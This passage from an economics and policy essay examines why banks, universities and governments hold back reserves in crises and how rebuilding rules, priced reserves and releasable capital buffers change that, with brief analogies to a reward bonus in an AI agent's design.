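A bank may refuse to spend a liquid asset because it expects to need it more later, which means that λ, the future value of the asset, is high. It may also refuse in order to avoid the consequences of a lower published ratio, which have the same effect as the reserve bonus β. The two motives lead to the same behaviour in most circumstances, but to different behaviour when the consequences of a low ratio change and the danger stays the same.

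In a 2019 Basel Committee survey, supervisors in 13 of 23 jurisdictions reported signs that banks would hesitate to spend liquid assets in a crisis. Thirteen named the supervisor's likely response as a reason, and 18 named the market's reaction. Banks also fear that a lower liquidity ratio could hurt their credit rating, although Saporta points out that most rating agencies give the ratio only a limited role.

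The way banks publish the ratio may add to the pressure. The Basel rules require averages, which smooth out brief falls, but many large British and European banks also publish a single day's figure. Two jurisdictions told the committee that figures due at the end of March 2020 had influenced what banks did. Four said that publishing averages had helped banks whose ratios briefly fell below 100% avoid a bad market reaction. This suggests that banks could spend more freely if fewer people saw each movement in the ratio, though the evidence relies on supervisors' impressions of the market.

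The Bank of England cites more direct evidence from interviews with the treasurers of seven American banks, who all said they would not spend liquid assets if doing so took the ratio below 100%. Some banks had borrowed for longer terms during the pandemic, and one had sold other assets at a discount, "solely to protect their regulatory liquidity ratios". These banks did not think they needed such steps to manage their cash, which rules out caution as the motive. But the sample is small, and the Bank Policy Institute, which published the interviews, is a trade association whose members would gain from looser rules.

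The 2019 exercise also suggests that banks were defending the ratio. They were working from a scenario, so uncertainty should have affected them less than in a real crisis, yet they still planned to finish above 100%. The Bank of England concluded that a major reason was that banks had to publish the ratio and feared looking weaker than other banks. Some banks, however, said they were guarding against a worse crisis. The exercise recorded what banks told their regulator they planned to do, and a bank might be less careful about the ratio if its survival were at stake.

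When the pandemic began, British regulators told banks to keep serving customers even if their liquidity ratios fell significantly below 100%. Some banks then relaxed their internal targets or considered doing so. The announcement gave banks no additional cash, so the response suggests that fear of the regulator had kept those targets high. Internationally, however, more banks left their targets unchanged than lowered them.

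South Korea went further and lowered the requirement itself, and Doerr and Drehmann report that banks there used their buffers. Governments and central banks were supporting the economy at the same time, so the danger of running out of cash was probably falling too. Neither case fully separates the two motives.

The regulatory ratio cannot explain all hoarding. The Basel Committee notes that banks were reluctant to spend liquid assets during the 2007–09 crisis, before the ratio existed. Banks would probably still hoard in a crisis without the rule, but they would have less reason to stop at exactly 100%.

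### Credit lines in March 2020

A credit line lets a firm borrow up to an agreed limit whenever it wants. This borrowing lowers the ratio sharply, so a bank trying to maintain the ratio has a particular reason to discourage it. Darst and colleagues studied American banks in the first weeks of the pandemic to test whether those with less room above the requirement did so.

The researchers combined confidential loan records with the liquidity reports of 29 bank holding companies, which gave them 174,526 quarterly observations of bank-borrower pairs from 2017 to 2024. They classified a bank as having a high buffer if its ratio was more than 20 percentage points above its requirement at the end of 2019. These banks averaged 45 points above their requirements, and the others averaged 16.

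The study simultaneously compares banks with high and low buffers, firms with large and small amounts of unused credit, and the first quarter of 2020 with other quarters. Like the European study of lending during the pandemic, it compares how much different banks lent to the same firm.

A bank cannot ignore a credit line it has promised. But several banks often share one line, and the bank that manages it may steer drawings towards members with more liquid assets. Banks closer to the requirement may also tighten terms other than the price.

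The extra 10.5% of credit from banks with high buffers is small in dollar terms. For the firms that account for the result, it is about $0.2 million per banking relationship, or 0.5% of the credit they had been promised. Firms with large unused credit lines and no loan terms that stopped them from drawing received 16.6% more credit from banks with high buffers. The researchers found no extra support for other types of firm. The overall difference had disappeared by the second quarter of 2020.

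The statistical evidence is fairly weak. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, so chance alone would produce a gap this large almost one time in ten. When the researchers counted only the credit that firms could draw without breaking other loan terms, the estimate fell from 0.100 to 0.072 and was no longer significant.

Comparing a bank's overall liquidity ratio with its buffer above the required minimum helps show why it holds back from lending. American banks must hold liquid assets equal to 100%, 85% or 70% of their expected outflows, depending on their size and business. A bank at 120% with a requirement of 100% has more liquid assets relative to its expected outflows than a bank at 110% with a requirement of 70%. The first bank should lend more freely if banks are worried about running out of cash, but the second should if they are defending the requirement, because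 it is 40 points above its minimum and the first is only 20 points above.

With both measures in the same calculation, the estimated effect was 0.093 for a high buffer and 0.016 for a high overall ratio. Darst and colleagues call this decisive evidence that the buffer is what matters. But their figures imply a standard error of about 0.05 for each estimate, so the difference of 0.077 could easily be due to chance. The result favours defence of the requirement over caution as the explanation, but does not settle the question.

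This evidence also does not show that banks stopped lending when they reached the requirement, because even the low-buffer group was well above it on average. If the requirement explains the gap in lending, these banks were protecting a margin they could have used without breaking any rule.

### University endowments

No regulator sets a liquidity ratio for universities, so their endowments can show whether holders protect a level of reserves that the law does not require. An endowment is a fund of invested gifts that helps pay a university's running costs. Each year, many universities spend a fixed percentage of the fund's average value over the past several years, so a bad year in the markets does not immediately cause a large budget cut.

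Suppose a university annually pays out 5% of its endowment's average value over the past three years. The endowment has been worth $1,000 million for years and then falls to $700 million. The three-year average is now $900 million, so the payout falls from $50 million to $45 million, which is 6.4% of what remains. The university loses only 10% of its endowment income, although the fund has lost 30% of its value. If the university instead cuts the payout to $35 million, it keeps $10 million more in the fund, but its staff and students bear the full 30% cut.

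*How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2014) found that American universities tended to cut payouts below the level their own policies called for after a loss in the same year, but did not raise them similarly after a gain. This contradicts the idea that universities use endowments to smooth spending or insure against bad times. Losses also led to staff cuts.

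The researchers found that universities made especially large cuts to payouts after a loss when the endowment was close to its value at the start of the current president's term. A university might have good reasons to pay out less after a loss, since markets could fall further or donations could dry up, and either would raise the value of keeping the money. But the endowment's value when the president took office has little to do with what the university will need in future. It does offer a simple way to judge the president, who may not want to leave behind a smaller fund than they inherited.

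The study can therefore identify attempts to defend a particular number better than most of the research on banks can, but only for the part of the cuts that depends on the endowment's value when the president took office. General caution could explain the rest.

### Currency reserves

Governments and central banks hold foreign currency reserves to pay for imports and debts if foreign money stops coming in, and to slow a fall in their own currency. Many emerging economies built up large reserves before the 2008 crisis. In *The Financial Crisis and Sizable International Reserves Depletion* (2009), Aizenman and Sun examined what these countries did with their reserves.

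Only about half of the countries spent a sizable part of their reserves. These were generally countries, such as large oil exporters, that had built up reserves in line with their exposure to trade. They spent quickly at first, then slowed sharply within about seven months, after losing no more than a third of their reserves. In the other countries, financial exposure explained more of the reserves built up before the crisis.

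Aizenman and Sun conclude that fear of losing reserves constrained these countries more than fear of letting their currencies fall. That would be close to the behaviour of banks near 100%. Foreign lenders watch a country's reserves and may withdraw their money if those reserves fall quickly, which would reduce them further.

The evidence cannot show whether this fear was excessive. In early 2009, nobody knew how long the crisis would last, and a country with large foreign debts had good reason to keep most of its reserves for later. A government that stopped after spending a third of its reserves may have wanted to keep the visible total from falling further, or it may have been saving the rest in case the crisis got worse.

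Countries, unlike banks, could also absorb the shock through a fall in their currency, which makes imports more expensive and exports cheaper, so the country needs less foreign money. In *Exchange Market Pressure and Absorption by International Reserves* (2012), Aizenman and Hutchison found that emerging economies absorbed the shock mainly through weaker currencies and much less by spending reserves. They acknowledge that governments may have chosen this, either to protect their reserves or to help exporters. But they also acknowledge that markets may have moved too fast for governments to respond, in which case much of the reserves went unspent without anyone deciding to save them.

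## How rebuilding rules delay spending and recovery

The holder of a reserve usually has to restore it after spending from it. The expected burden of rebuilding makes the holder less willing to spend. Rebuilding also takes resources away from the recovery, and if the deadline is short, it may do so while people still badly need them.

### Rebuilding too early or too late

In the earlier reservoir example, rain replaced each unit of water at no cost. Suppose instead that the town has to replace it after n months with water that farms would otherwise use. Even without a bonus, the agent should then release a unit only if

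v > λₙ + γⁿC,

where λₙ is the harm that the missing unit would have prevented before its replacement arrives, and C is the harm to the farms when the town takes their water. A longer wait raises λₙ because the town is exposed for longer, but it may lower C if the drought ends in the meantime.

Let each month without the unit add 0.374 points of expected harm, which gives a λ of 3 over ten months, as before. The drought ends in month eight. Taking a unit from the farms does 6 points of harm before then and 1 point afterwards.

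| Replacement due after | Expected harm while the unit is missing | Discounted cost of replacing it | Release if v exceeds | Threshold with a bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.07 | 5.14 | 6.21 | 7.07 |
| 10 months | 3.00 | 0.60 | 3.60 | 6.01 |
| 24 months | 5.30 | 0.29 | 5.59 | 9.84 |

If the water would prevent 5 points of harm now, releasing it is worthwhile only with the ten-month deadline. An agent with the bonus refuses under all three deadlines and is most reluctant under the longest, because it loses a bonus for every month of the wait.

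The three-month deadline also does damage if the agent has already released the water. Replacing a unit in month three instead of month ten loses about 4.5 more points and avoids only about 1.9 points of expected harm.

### When spending capital pays

A bank's share price reflects the cost of rebuilding its capital. In *Usability of Bank Capital Buffers*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Abad and Garcia Pascual (2022) ask when shareholders would gain if a bank chose to spend capital on extra lending. They exclude capital lost on bad loans because the bank has no choice about those losses.

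In their main case, each bank lowers its capital ratio by 2.5 percentage points and has to pass three tests:

- The bank has at least 2.5 points of headroom, so the drawdown does not trigger payout limits.
- It can return to its own target ratio out of profits within three years, and it did not enter the pandemic with an exceptional burden of bad loans.
- After three years, its shares are worth more than if it had spent nothing. The gain must include a return on the capital spent of twice what shareholders normally expect.

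A bank that passes the headroom test never enters the regulatory buffer. The pressure to rebuild therefore comes mainly from investors, who expect the bank to return to its announced target.

One example is the typical bank in the quarter of the sample with the lowest share prices relative to capital. If its assets are €200 million, it has €13.9 million of capital, a capital ratio of 13% and a profit of €0.76 million a year. Its shares are worth only €4.8 million, which implies that investors want an annual return of 15.8%.

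Lowering the ratio to 10.5% lets the bank expand its loans by 24%. If the new loans are as profitable as the old ones, they earn another €0.18 million a year. At a required return of 15.8%, that income is worth

€0.18 million / 0.158 = €1.1 million.

The bank needs another €3.3 million of capital to get back to 13% with the larger loan book. That is about three times the value of the new lending and more than two-thirds of the bank's market value. The bank keeps about €0.5 million of profit a year, so closing the gap takes almost seven years.

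In the full model, the shares are worth €2.4 million after three years if the bank spends the capital and €4.8 million if it does not. To pass the test, they would have to be worth €5.5 million.

The model may exaggerate the loss because it seems to count part of the shortfall twice. It values the bank's profits as if they had to support the full target level of capital, applies that valuation to the smaller amount the bank actually has, and then also subtracts the shortfall. Immediately after the drawdown, the model values the shares at €1.5 million, but adding the €1.1 million and subtracting the €3.3 million gives €2.6 million. The bank loses heavily either way, but the difference could matter for banks closer to breaking even.

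### Why so few banks pass

Abad and Garcia Pascual applied the tests to 71 listed banks in 23 countries. Together, these banks made up about 60% of the market value of the world's banks. They used the banks' own capital targets and analysts' three-year forecasts as of January 2021, and weighted each bank by its market value in the results.

| Test | Passing with a drawdown of 2.5 points | Passing with a drawdown of 1 point |
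|---|---|---|
| Enough headroom | 54% | 70% |
| Rebuilding within three years | 65% | 95% |
| Sufficient return | 21% | 21% |
| All tests | 3.3% | 5.9% |

Few banks pass every test because the banks that would profit from spending capital tend to have little to spare. Many of these low-capital banks are American and keep their capital close to the requirement.

The researchers chose the thresholds for the rebuilding and return tests. They say four-fifths of banks fail to reach even the point where shareholders would be indifferent, but the return test requires a premium above that point. Some of these banks might reach that point and still fail the return test.

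The forecasts also describe a return to normal business, so they leave out the losses that banks might avoid if their lending prevented a deep recession. Abad and Garcia Pascual separately compared the cost of spending capital with the capital banks would lose in a severe recession. The cost still exceeded that loss for about 60% of banks with the larger drawdown and about half with the smaller one. This comparison assumes that the extra lending prevents the recession completely, which no bank could achieve alone.

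If the authority releases a buffer equal to the 2.5-point drawdown, every bank has enough headroom and 19% pass all the tests. If investors also expect banks to restore only half of what they spend, that share rises to 37%. Abad and Garcia Pascual therefore propose telling investors in advance that banks will rebuild only half, over three years.

Some evidence from the pandemic fits this account. Fewer than 20% of the banks lowered their capital targets, although many requirements had fallen. The researchers also cite ECB work in which lower requirements increased lending more when banks thought the change was permanent. A temporary cut frees the same capital at first, but the bank expects to have to rebuild it. But the permanent and temporary cuts applied to different parts of the requirement, so the duty to rebuild may not explain the whole difference.

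Extending the deadline for rebuilding reserves may help less than reducing the amount to be rebuilt, because investors tend to focus on the final requirement rather than the transition. They also had reason to doubt that relief would last. Norway and Canada, for example, cut one buffer and raised another, which could cancel the benefit.

### Rebuilding by lending less

Once a bank has spent capital, it can raise its capital ratio quickly by shrinking its loan book. Abad and Garcia Pascual calculate how long the typical low-priced bank would take to rebuild under different policies. These figures come from separate calculations, so they differ slightly from those in the example above.

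| Policy after the drawdown | Years to rebuild |
|---|---|
| Cut risk-weighted loans by 4% a year | 2 |
| Keep loans constant and pay no dividends | 5 |
| Keep loans constant and pay normal dividends | 7 |
| Increase loans by 1% a year | 15 |
| Increase loans by 2% a year | More than 20 |

Only the first policy meets a three-year deadline, and it requires the bank to reduce the lending that the drawdown was meant to support. Stopping dividends avoids that reduction but takes five years. Rebuilding is easier for a profitable bank, since the typical bank in the highest-priced quarter can rebuild in about three years with normal dividends and constant lending.

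The same conflict can arise in public budgets. American states keep rainy day funds to cover falls in tax revenue. Suppose a state withdraws $900 million in a recession and must repay it in three equal yearly instalments. If revenue is still $300 million below normal when the first instalment falls due, the repayment doubles the gap the state must close through spending cuts or higher taxes, to $600 million. A state that expects this may withdraw less and cut services sooner.

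Abad and Garcia Pascual object to a proposal by Campa (2020) to use more releasable buffers and to rebuild them faster and by more in good times. They argue that investors would anticipate the rebuilding, and banks would then refuse to spend the buffers.

The proposal to rebuild only half the buffer after each crisis also has a drawback. A bank that spends a 2.5-point buffer and rebuilds half of it enters the next crisis with 1.25 points. If it does the same again, it enters the following crisis with about 0.6. Banks would find each drawdown easier to recover from, but they would have a smaller buffer to spend each time.

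### Three approaches to the liquidity ratio

During the pandemic, regulators had to decide when banks should restore their liquidity coverage ratios. British regulators set no period for rebuilding. Saporta contrasts this with India, which restored the requirement in stages, and Mexico, which set a final date.

In April 2020, the *Basel III Framework on Liquidity Standards* from India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, lowered the requirement from 100% to 80% until the end of September, with a rise to 90% in October and a return to 100% in April 2021. A bank that fell below the current level had to prepare a restoration plan for its supervisors. If a bank expected outflows of ₹100 million and started at exactly 100%, it could spend ₹20 million. If it spent all of that, it had to replace ₹10 million by October unless its expected outflows fell, regardless of how the pandemic was going.

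Mexico suspended some of the corrective measures for banks that fell below 100%. According to Chambers' *COVID-19 Temporary Exemptions to Banking Liquidity Requirements*, the exemptions ran for six months from 28 February 2020, and the authorities could extend them for another six. Two weeks before the extended period ended in March 2021, the committee in charge, the Comité de Regulación de Liquidez Bancaria (2021), announced a further six months of exemptions, followed by a six-month phase-out. It wanted to avoid abrupt corrections in banks' behaviour, which ending all the relief at once could cause.

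Britain set no deadline for rebuilding reserves, but banks were still reluctant to spend them. They took or planned defensive steps, including declining to renew funding and refusing to buy back short-term company debt. A bank may have plenty of time to rebuild, but it cannot be certain of that when it decides whether to spend.

In Mexico, few banks seem to have needed the exemptions. The banking regulator, CNBV, reported in *Coeficiente de Cobertura de Liquidez a junio 2020* (2020) that all banks met the requirement in June 2020, with a median ratio of 224%. But the median shows little about the weakest banks, and the exemptions let banks count some assets that would otherwise no longer have qualified.

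This evidence does not show which approach works best. Central banks in ten major economies expanded their balance sheets by more than $8 trillion in under a year, and Saporta reports that liquidity ratios were higher at the end of 2020 than at the start. A proper comparison would need banks that had little outside help and faced similar cash losses under different rebuilding deadlines.

### Waiting for the recovery

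A fixed deadline works well only if the crisis ends in time. In the reservoir example, the ten-month deadline made it worthwhile to release water because the drought ended in month eight. If the drought lasted until month 14, replacing a unit in month ten would still do 6 points of harm to the farms. The release threshold would rise from 3.60 to 6.59, so the agent should keep the water.

If the rule instead required the town to replace the water two months after the drought ended, replacement would come in month 16 and the threshold would be 4.63. The town would be exposed for longer, but releasing the water to prevent 5 points of harm would again be worthwhile.

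In its 2020 capital guidance, the ECB allowed banks to operate below the top of their buffers until at least the end of 2022. It also promised not to make them start rebuilding before their capital had reached its lowest point, and said it would set a timetable for each bank later.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules for the G20 countries, took a similar view of how governments should end pandemic support. It advised them to take a "flexible, state-contingent approach" and withdraw support gradually (quoted in regreport.info, *Resiliency of banking system on display during pandemic*, 2021). It considered ending support too soon a greater threat to financial stability than ending it too late (reported in Jones, *Get your COVID relief exit plan ready, regulator tells the G20*, 2021). That judgement does not automatically apply to reserves, because a holder that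 waits too long to rebuild them may face the next shock with nothing to spend.

The main objection to tying rebuilding to recovery is that the holder can postpone rebuilding indefinitely. There is nearly always some sign that the recovery is incomplete, and the holder has a reason to delay because resources put into a reserve have other uses. If the town never replaces the water, the expected harm totals 7.48 points per unit, more than the 5 points that releasing it prevented. Abad and Garcia Pascual worry that a bank that takes more than five years to rebuild may still be short of capital late in the next economic cycle.

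Authorities can postpone a calendar deadline too, as Mexico did. But the Mexican committee had to announce a new date and explain why, whereas a holder that judges its own recovery can delay without telling anyone. Abad and Garcia Pascual also point to the opposite risk, that supervisors who have promised plenty of time will demand faster rebuilding once the economy improves. If banks expect this, the promise does little to encourage them to spend their reserves.

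A rule could limit both risks by starting the rebuilding when a published measure outside the holder's control reaches a set level. It could also set a minimum and maximum pace, and require an outside authority to approve any delay past a final date. If a crisis outlasted that date, the authority would still have to choose between rebuilding during the emergency and granting another extension.

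## Reserve targets that change with conditions

A rule that delays rebuilding until a published measure shows recovery makes the timing of rebuilding depend on conditions. With a state-dependent target, the amount of reserves to be held also depends on conditions, falling in a crisis and rising again afterwards. Electricity systems achieve this by pricing reserves, and bank regulators do it by lowering requirements. The designer of an AI agent could do it by changing the agent's reward.

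### Pricing stored water

Hydropower dam operators decide each day how much water to turn into electricity and how much to keep. They compare the savings from generating now with the water value, λ, which is the expected saving from keeping one more unit of water for later. They calculate λ from forecasts of rain, demand and fuel costs.

Suppose a grid needs 100 megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity in autumn and another 100 in winter. In each season, gas plants can supply 60 MWh at €50 per MWh, and oil generators can supply 30 more at €120 per MWh. Any shortfall causes blackouts, which the operator counts as €1,000 of harm per MWh. The dam holds 60 units of water, and each unit generates one MWh. Winter is equally likely to be wet, with enough rain to meet all demand, or dry, with no rain.

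The operator works backwards from winter. A stored unit saves nothing in a wet winter. In a dry winter, the first 10 units prevent blackouts, the next 30 replace oil and the rest replace gas. The chance of a dry winter is 50%, so each unit's water value is half of what it would save in a dry winter.

| Units of water | Saving per unit if released in autumn | Saving per unit in a dry winter | Water value per unit kept |
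|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | €1,000 | €1,000 | €500 |
| Next 30 | €120 | €120 | €60 |
| Last 20 | €50 | €50 | €25 |

In autumn, the operator should release 40 units, because each saves at least €120 of gas and would be worth at most €60 if kept. The next unit would save only €50, so the operator should keep the remaining 20.

This calculation also lowers the reserve in an emergency. If half the gas plants failed in autumn and returned by winter, the 41st to 50th units released would replace oil at €120 instead of gas at €50, so the operator would release 50 units and keep 10. Nobody has to declare a crisis or choose a new target, because the level follows from the two sets of savings.

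A plan that ends too soon releases too much water. An operator who planned only for autumn would treat leftover water as worthless and release all 60 units. The last 20 would save €1,000 of gas but give up €5,600 of expected savings in winter. Adding winter to the plan corrects the autumn decision, but water left at the end of winter then has no value in the plan. Operators therefore assign a value to water left at the end of the plan, often using a less detailed calculation that looks further ahead.

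This does not break the rule that a shaping potential must be zero in the final state, because that rule applies when the agent's task itself ends. At the dam, only the calculation ends, and customers will still need electricity the next day.

The result also depends heavily on the forecast. If the operator put the chance of a dry winter at 40%, the units that replace oil would be worth €48, so it would release another 10 units. At 4%, even the units that prevent blackouts would be worth only €40, and the operator would empty the reservoir. The calculation is also much harder for real systems. Ten reservoirs with 100 possible levels each have 10²⁰ combinations, so operators have to approximate.

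### A price that rises as reserves fall

An electricity grid has many power plants with different owners, and each owner responds to prices. Its operating reserve is spare capacity that can start supplying power at short notice. An operating reserve demand curve sets a price for this capacity that rises as less of it remains. A simple version is

reserve price = chance of a shortage × (value of lost load − cost of energy),

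where the value of lost load is the harm that one MWh of blackouts does. The table uses a value of $9,000, an energy cost of $50 and invented chances of a shortage.

| Reserve left (megawatts) | Chance of a shortage | Reserve price per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0.1% | $9 |
| 4,000 | 5% | $448 |
| 3,000 | 25% | $2,238 |
| 2,000 or less | 100% | $8,950 |

The market adds the price it pays for reserves to the price of energy. With 4,000 megawatts of reserves left, a plant that costs $50 per MWh to run earns $448 per MWh for standing ready. If it generates instead, it sells at $498 and keeps $448 after paying its costs. The owner therefore loses nothing when the operator calls on the plant. A reserve bonus pays only for holding reserves, so the owner would lose it by generating.

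Setting the curve requires an estimate of the chance of a shortage at each level of reserves, usually based on past forecasting errors, and a decision about how much harm blackouts do. The curve also works only if plants can respond to high prices. Texas introduced such a curve in 2014. When a winter storm froze power plants and gas supplies there in February 2021, the price of electricity stayed at its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for several days, but millions of people still lost power. A high price can encourage owners to prepare for the next storm, but plants that are already frozen cannot respond by producing more electricity.

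Grid operators also keep a minimum reserve. They cut off power to some customers before using the last of it, because an uncontrolled collapse of the whole grid would do more harm than planned blackouts.

### Letting an authority lower the requirement

A price of this kind would be hard to set for bank capital, because much of the harm from a refused loan falls on the firm and its workers, and no market measures that harm hour by hour. Regulators instead change how much capital banks must hold.

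Their main tool is the countercyclical capital buffer, which they raise as risks build up and release when trouble comes. Saporta explains that authorities set it using a range of indicators and their own judgement about the future. A simulation by Minnella, Pereira and Tereanu (2026), in *The devil in the DeTail*, an ECB working paper, replaces that judgement with a fixed rule:

- If smoothed annual credit growth is below 6.5%, the buffer is zero.
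- Between 6.5% and 20%, it is 0.185 × (credit growth − 6.5%), rounded down to the nearest quarter point.
- Above 20%, it is 2.5% of risk-weighted assets.
- If average unemployment over three months exceeds 5%, the buffer drops to zero at once.

For example, the rule sets a buffer of 1% when credit growth is 12%. Banks get 12 months' notice of any increase in the buffer, so they can build capital gradually, but a release takes effect immediately.

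An authority can release only what banks have already built up, and credit growth may not signal a crisis in advance. In 2019, according to Saporta, Bank of England staff estimated that a systemic crisis would call for a buffer of 3.5 to 5 percentage points. They doubted gradual increases would reach this level before a crisis began. Kalinowski and Couppey-Soubeyran (2026) explain in *Banking Regulation and Competitiveness of the EU Banking sector* that releasing the buffer during the pandemic brought only limited relief because most European authorities had barely activated it beforehand.

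The Bank of England and several other authorities have responded by setting a positive rate even in normal times. Finadium's *ECB and ESRB urge “positive neutral” approach to countercyclical capital buffers* lists the need to build the buffer in good time among the main reasons countries adopt this approach. It relies less on the authority's forecasts, because the buffer is available even if nobody predicted the shock. But banks have to hold the extra capital even in years without a shock.

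### Releasing the conservation buffer and the liquidity ratio

Saporta argues that to prepare for very large shocks, regulators must either set a high countercyclical buffer in normal times, which she considers inefficient, or make the capital conservation buffer releasable too. Releasing the conservation buffer would give banks much more room, but it would also bring them closer to the minimum. She therefore suggests using stress tests before a release to check that banks could absorb further losses without falling below it.

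A release would also lift the payout limits just when banks needed to conserve capital. Saporta proposes temporary limits on payouts by all banks, whatever their capital ratios. If every bank stopped paying dividends, investors could not take one bank's decision to stop as a sign that it was weak.

Bondholders may matter more than shareholders here. Shareholders who miss a dividend still have a claim on the bank's future profits, but a skipped coupon on an additional tier 1 bond is lost for good. Saporta cites research by Bank of England staff and others on 70 large banks, which found that those with little headroom and more of these bonds defended their capital ratios harder during the pandemic and cut lending, especially to riskier borrowers. The authorities that restricted payouts in 2020 did not restrict these coupons. Including them in a general limit would be a much larger step and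 might make the bonds more expensive for banks to issue.

SUERF (2023), a note published by a European forum of central bankers and financial economists, rejects the argument for releasing structural buffers such as the conservation buffer. It disputes that stigma explains why banks left their buffers unused, and argues that recent research is too weak to justify the change. It proposes first fixing the overlaps between requirements and making the countercyclical buffer more flexible.

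Authorities could lower the required liquidity coverage ratio in the same way, as India and South Korea did in the pandemic. But banks may not use the extra room if their own rules stay the same. Saporta reports that British banks' recovery plans typically call for urgent measures to raise liquidity well before the ratio falls to 100%, and that banks may struggle to change these triggers quickly in a crisis. Some banks may also have to notify investors in their debt if the ratio drops below 100%. Lowering the requirement would therefore work better if the thresholds for banks' internal measures and disclosures fell with it.

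The ratio can also exaggerate the loss of liquidity. When a bank has to post unusually large amounts of cash against its derivatives, its liquid assets fall and its expected outflows can rise too. If liquid assets fell from £60 million to £54 million while expected outflows rose from £50 million to £60 million, the ratio would drop from 120% to 90%, although the bank had used only a tenth of its liquid assets.

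Saporta raised these ideas in 2022 to start a discussion and expected the debate on capital to continue at the Basel Committee and the Financial Stability Board. The conservation buffer is still not releasable in Europe.

### Europe's plan for a single releasable buffer

In December 2025, the ECB proposed merging the European capital buffers into two, one that authorities could release and one that they could not (*Governing Council proposes simplification of EU banking rules*, 2025). The releasable buffer would combine the countercyclical buffer and the systemic risk buffer. The other would combine the conservation buffer with the higher of the two buffers for systemically important banks.

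Suppose a bank has a conservation buffer of 2.5%, a buffer of 1% for its importance to the financial system, a countercyclical buffer of 0.5% and a systemic risk buffer of 0.3%. The plan would merge these into a non-releasable buffer of 3.5% and a releasable one of 0.8%. Authorities can already lower both of the buffers that make up the 0.8%, so the merger alone would not free any more capital in a crisis. Reuters describes the plan as reducing the number of requirements without lowering them.

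The gain would have to come from clearer rules and better decisions about the size of the buffer. The ECB's *Simplification of the European prudential regulatory, supervisory and reporting framework* (2025) recommends a single exercise for setting all the requirements, perhaps starting from a revised EU stress test. It also says that national and European authorities should keep their present powers, which could be awkward if the authorities that now control different buffers disagree about when to release the combined one.

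Kalinowski and Couppey-Soubeyran, writing for the Veblen Institute, a French think tank, object that merging the buffers conflates two kinds of risk. The countercyclical buffer covers risks that rise and fall with the credit cycle, while the systemic risk buffer covers lasting weaknesses. They expect the combined buffer to be harder to understand and activate, and would rather keep the two separate and use the countercyclical buffer earlier.

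The distinction between the two buffers matters most when an authority releases capital. If 0.3 points of the combined buffer protect against banks' heavy exposure to one industry, that exposure does not disappear in a recession and may become more dangerous. Releasing all 0.8 points would remove this protection. If the authority kept back 0.3 points, it would need to explain why, and there would in effect be two buffers again. But lasting weaknesses can also cause the losses that the buffer is meant to absorb, so keeping this part fixed would repeat the problem of the last taxi, a reserve that cannot be used when it is needed.

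A contribution published by Eurofi in September 2025, before the ECB's proposal, favored phasing out the systemic risk buffer and keeping the countercyclical buffer as the only releasable one. It also warned that banks may still need the released capital to meet other requirements, a problem that neither kind of merger would solve by itself.

The ECB's plan has since gained official support but is not yet law. In April, the ESRB (2026) said its position aligned with the ECB's recommendations. In June, the European Banking Authority recommended the same releasable buffer, with a common method for setting it (Cyprus Mail, *EBA reveals comprehensive plan to simplify EU banking capital framework*, 2026). According to The Brussels Times' *EU banking overhaul targets cross-border barriers, burdensome rules*, the European Commission intends to simplify parts of the capital requirements and will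 present legislative proposals in the first quarter of 2027.

### How much a release might help

ECB economists have simulated releases in two different ways. *Simulating dynamic balance sheet reactions and macroprudential policy* (Couaillier, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) uses a model of the 96 largest euro area banks and 19 national economies to simulate the three-year recession in the 2025 EU stress test.

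In the first run, the banks had to keep their balance sheets constant, and their average capital ratio fell by 3.5 percentage points. In the second, they could cut loans and move into safer assets, and the ratio ended 0.83 points higher than in the first. In the third, the cuts in lending also affected the economy. The weaker economy caused more losses on loans, which reduced the gain to 0.56 points. GDP fell by about 2 percentage points more than in the first run, so the cuts gained the banks little capital and did a lot of harm to everyone else.

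In the last run, authorities released the countercyclical and systemic risk buffers, which averaged 0.8% of risk-weighted assets, at the start of the recession. After three years, credit was about 1.3% higher and GDP about 0.3% higher than without the release. Lending rose most at banks that met their requirement only because of the release, and less at banks that would have met it anyway.

The release therefore recovered only about an eighth of the GDP lost in the previous run. This comparison slightly understates the release's effect, because banks in the first run, with balance sheets held constant, lent more than they normally would in a recession. Part of the 2-point loss comes from removing this artificial support. However, the results may also overstate the effect. The researchers place their estimates at the medium to high end of earlier findings, and the simulation has authorities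 act at the very start of the recession, when real authorities may still be unsure that one has begun.

*The devil in the DeTail* models individual firms, households and banks that follow set rules, and credit booms and recessions develop from their interactions. Minnella and colleagues ran the model 100 times for 1,850 simulated months each and discarded the first 350 months of every run. They compared a fixed requirement of 10.5% with a minimum of 8% plus a releasable buffer of up to 2.5%. The table shows the buffer's effect in months of high unemployment.

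| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Credit growth, 25th percentile | About 2 points higher |
| Firms' default rate, 75th percentile | 0.7 points lower |
| Households' default rate, 75th percentile | 1.2 points lower |
| Bank losses, 75th percentile | 0.9 points lower |

The result for firms is uncertain because it is statistically significant only at the 80% confidence level. A release keeps some firms in business, but it also lets them borrow more, which makes them more vulnerable later. The median contraction in credit shortened from 4 years to 3.5.

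These benefits depend on how the simulated banks use capital. Each bank can add risk-weighted loans up to

capital / requirement − current risk-weighted assets.

A bank with €10.5 million of capital and €100 million of risk-weighted loans cannot lend any more at a requirement of 10.5%. If the requirement drops to 8%, it can add €31.25 million. The simulated bank does not fear stigma or having to rebuild the buffer, so it uses this extra capacity whenever customers want loans. Under the fixed requirement, it never lends out of the buffer. The simulation therefore compares a released buffer that banks use as fully as demand allows with a buffer they never use, which probably makes the difference larger than it would be among real banks.

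Rescues also cost nothing in the model. The central bank gives new capital to any bank that breaches its requirement, and no bank's failure harms the economy. Minnella and colleagues find that rescues are smaller and rarer with a releasable buffer, and take this as a sign of stronger banks. Some of the drop may occur just because a lower requirement is harder to breach.

They found almost no cost from building the buffer in good times, but they measured that cost against a permanent requirement of 8% and the benefit against a permanent 10.5%. They therefore did not compare both the costs and the benefits of the releasable buffer with those of any single alternative. The simulated recessions also grow out of credit booms, which give the authority time to fill the buffer, whereas a pandemic would not. The rule releases the buffer when unemployment exceeds 5%, but the model's average and median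 unemployment lie outside the range observed in EU countries and the United States.

### Suspending an agent's bonus

A designer can apply the same idea to an AI agent by suspending its reserve bonus in a crisis. In the reservoir example, a unit prevents 5 points of harm now or 3 later, and the bonus of 0.3 a month raises the threshold for releasing it to 5.41. If the designer suspends the bonus for the first k months of a wait of n months, the agent releases a unit when

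v > λ + β(γᵏ − γⁿ) / (1 − γ).

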